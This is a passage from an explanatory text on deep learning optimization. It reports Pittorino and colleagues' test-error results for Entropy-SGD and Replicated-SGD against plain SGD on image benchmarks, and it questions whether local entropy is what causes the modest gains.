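Pittorino and colleagues start both algorithms with a small γ, which favours wide regions, and raise it during training until the weights settle at the bottom of one region. The table shows some of their test errors on standard image data sets. Three of the methods use the same number of passes over the data, while in the last column each of the three copies gets as many passes as SGD.

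| Data and network | SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated-SGD | Replicated-SGD, three times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 | 20.5% | 20.1% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet50 | 45.2% | 41.7% | 41.5% | 39.2% |

The solutions were also flatter than those of SGD by a second measure, the average rise in training error after adding noise to each weight in proportion to its size. Ordinary SGD therefore does not find the widest regions available, and aiming for wider ones usually helps. For the same amount of computation, the gains on CIFAR-10 with the two residual networks are at most one percentage point. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, entropy-SGD brought no clear gain in test accuracy.

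It is also uncertain whether local entropy causes the gains. Pittorino and colleagues set the noise in the Langevin steps to 0.0001 and took only five steps at a time on the deep networks. With so little noise and so few steps, the inner loop can hardly measure the volume around the weights and mostly averages a short stretch of ordinary training. They note that with some settings at zero, the method reduces to Lookahead, an optimizer that also moves the weights part of the way along a short training run but has no entropy term.
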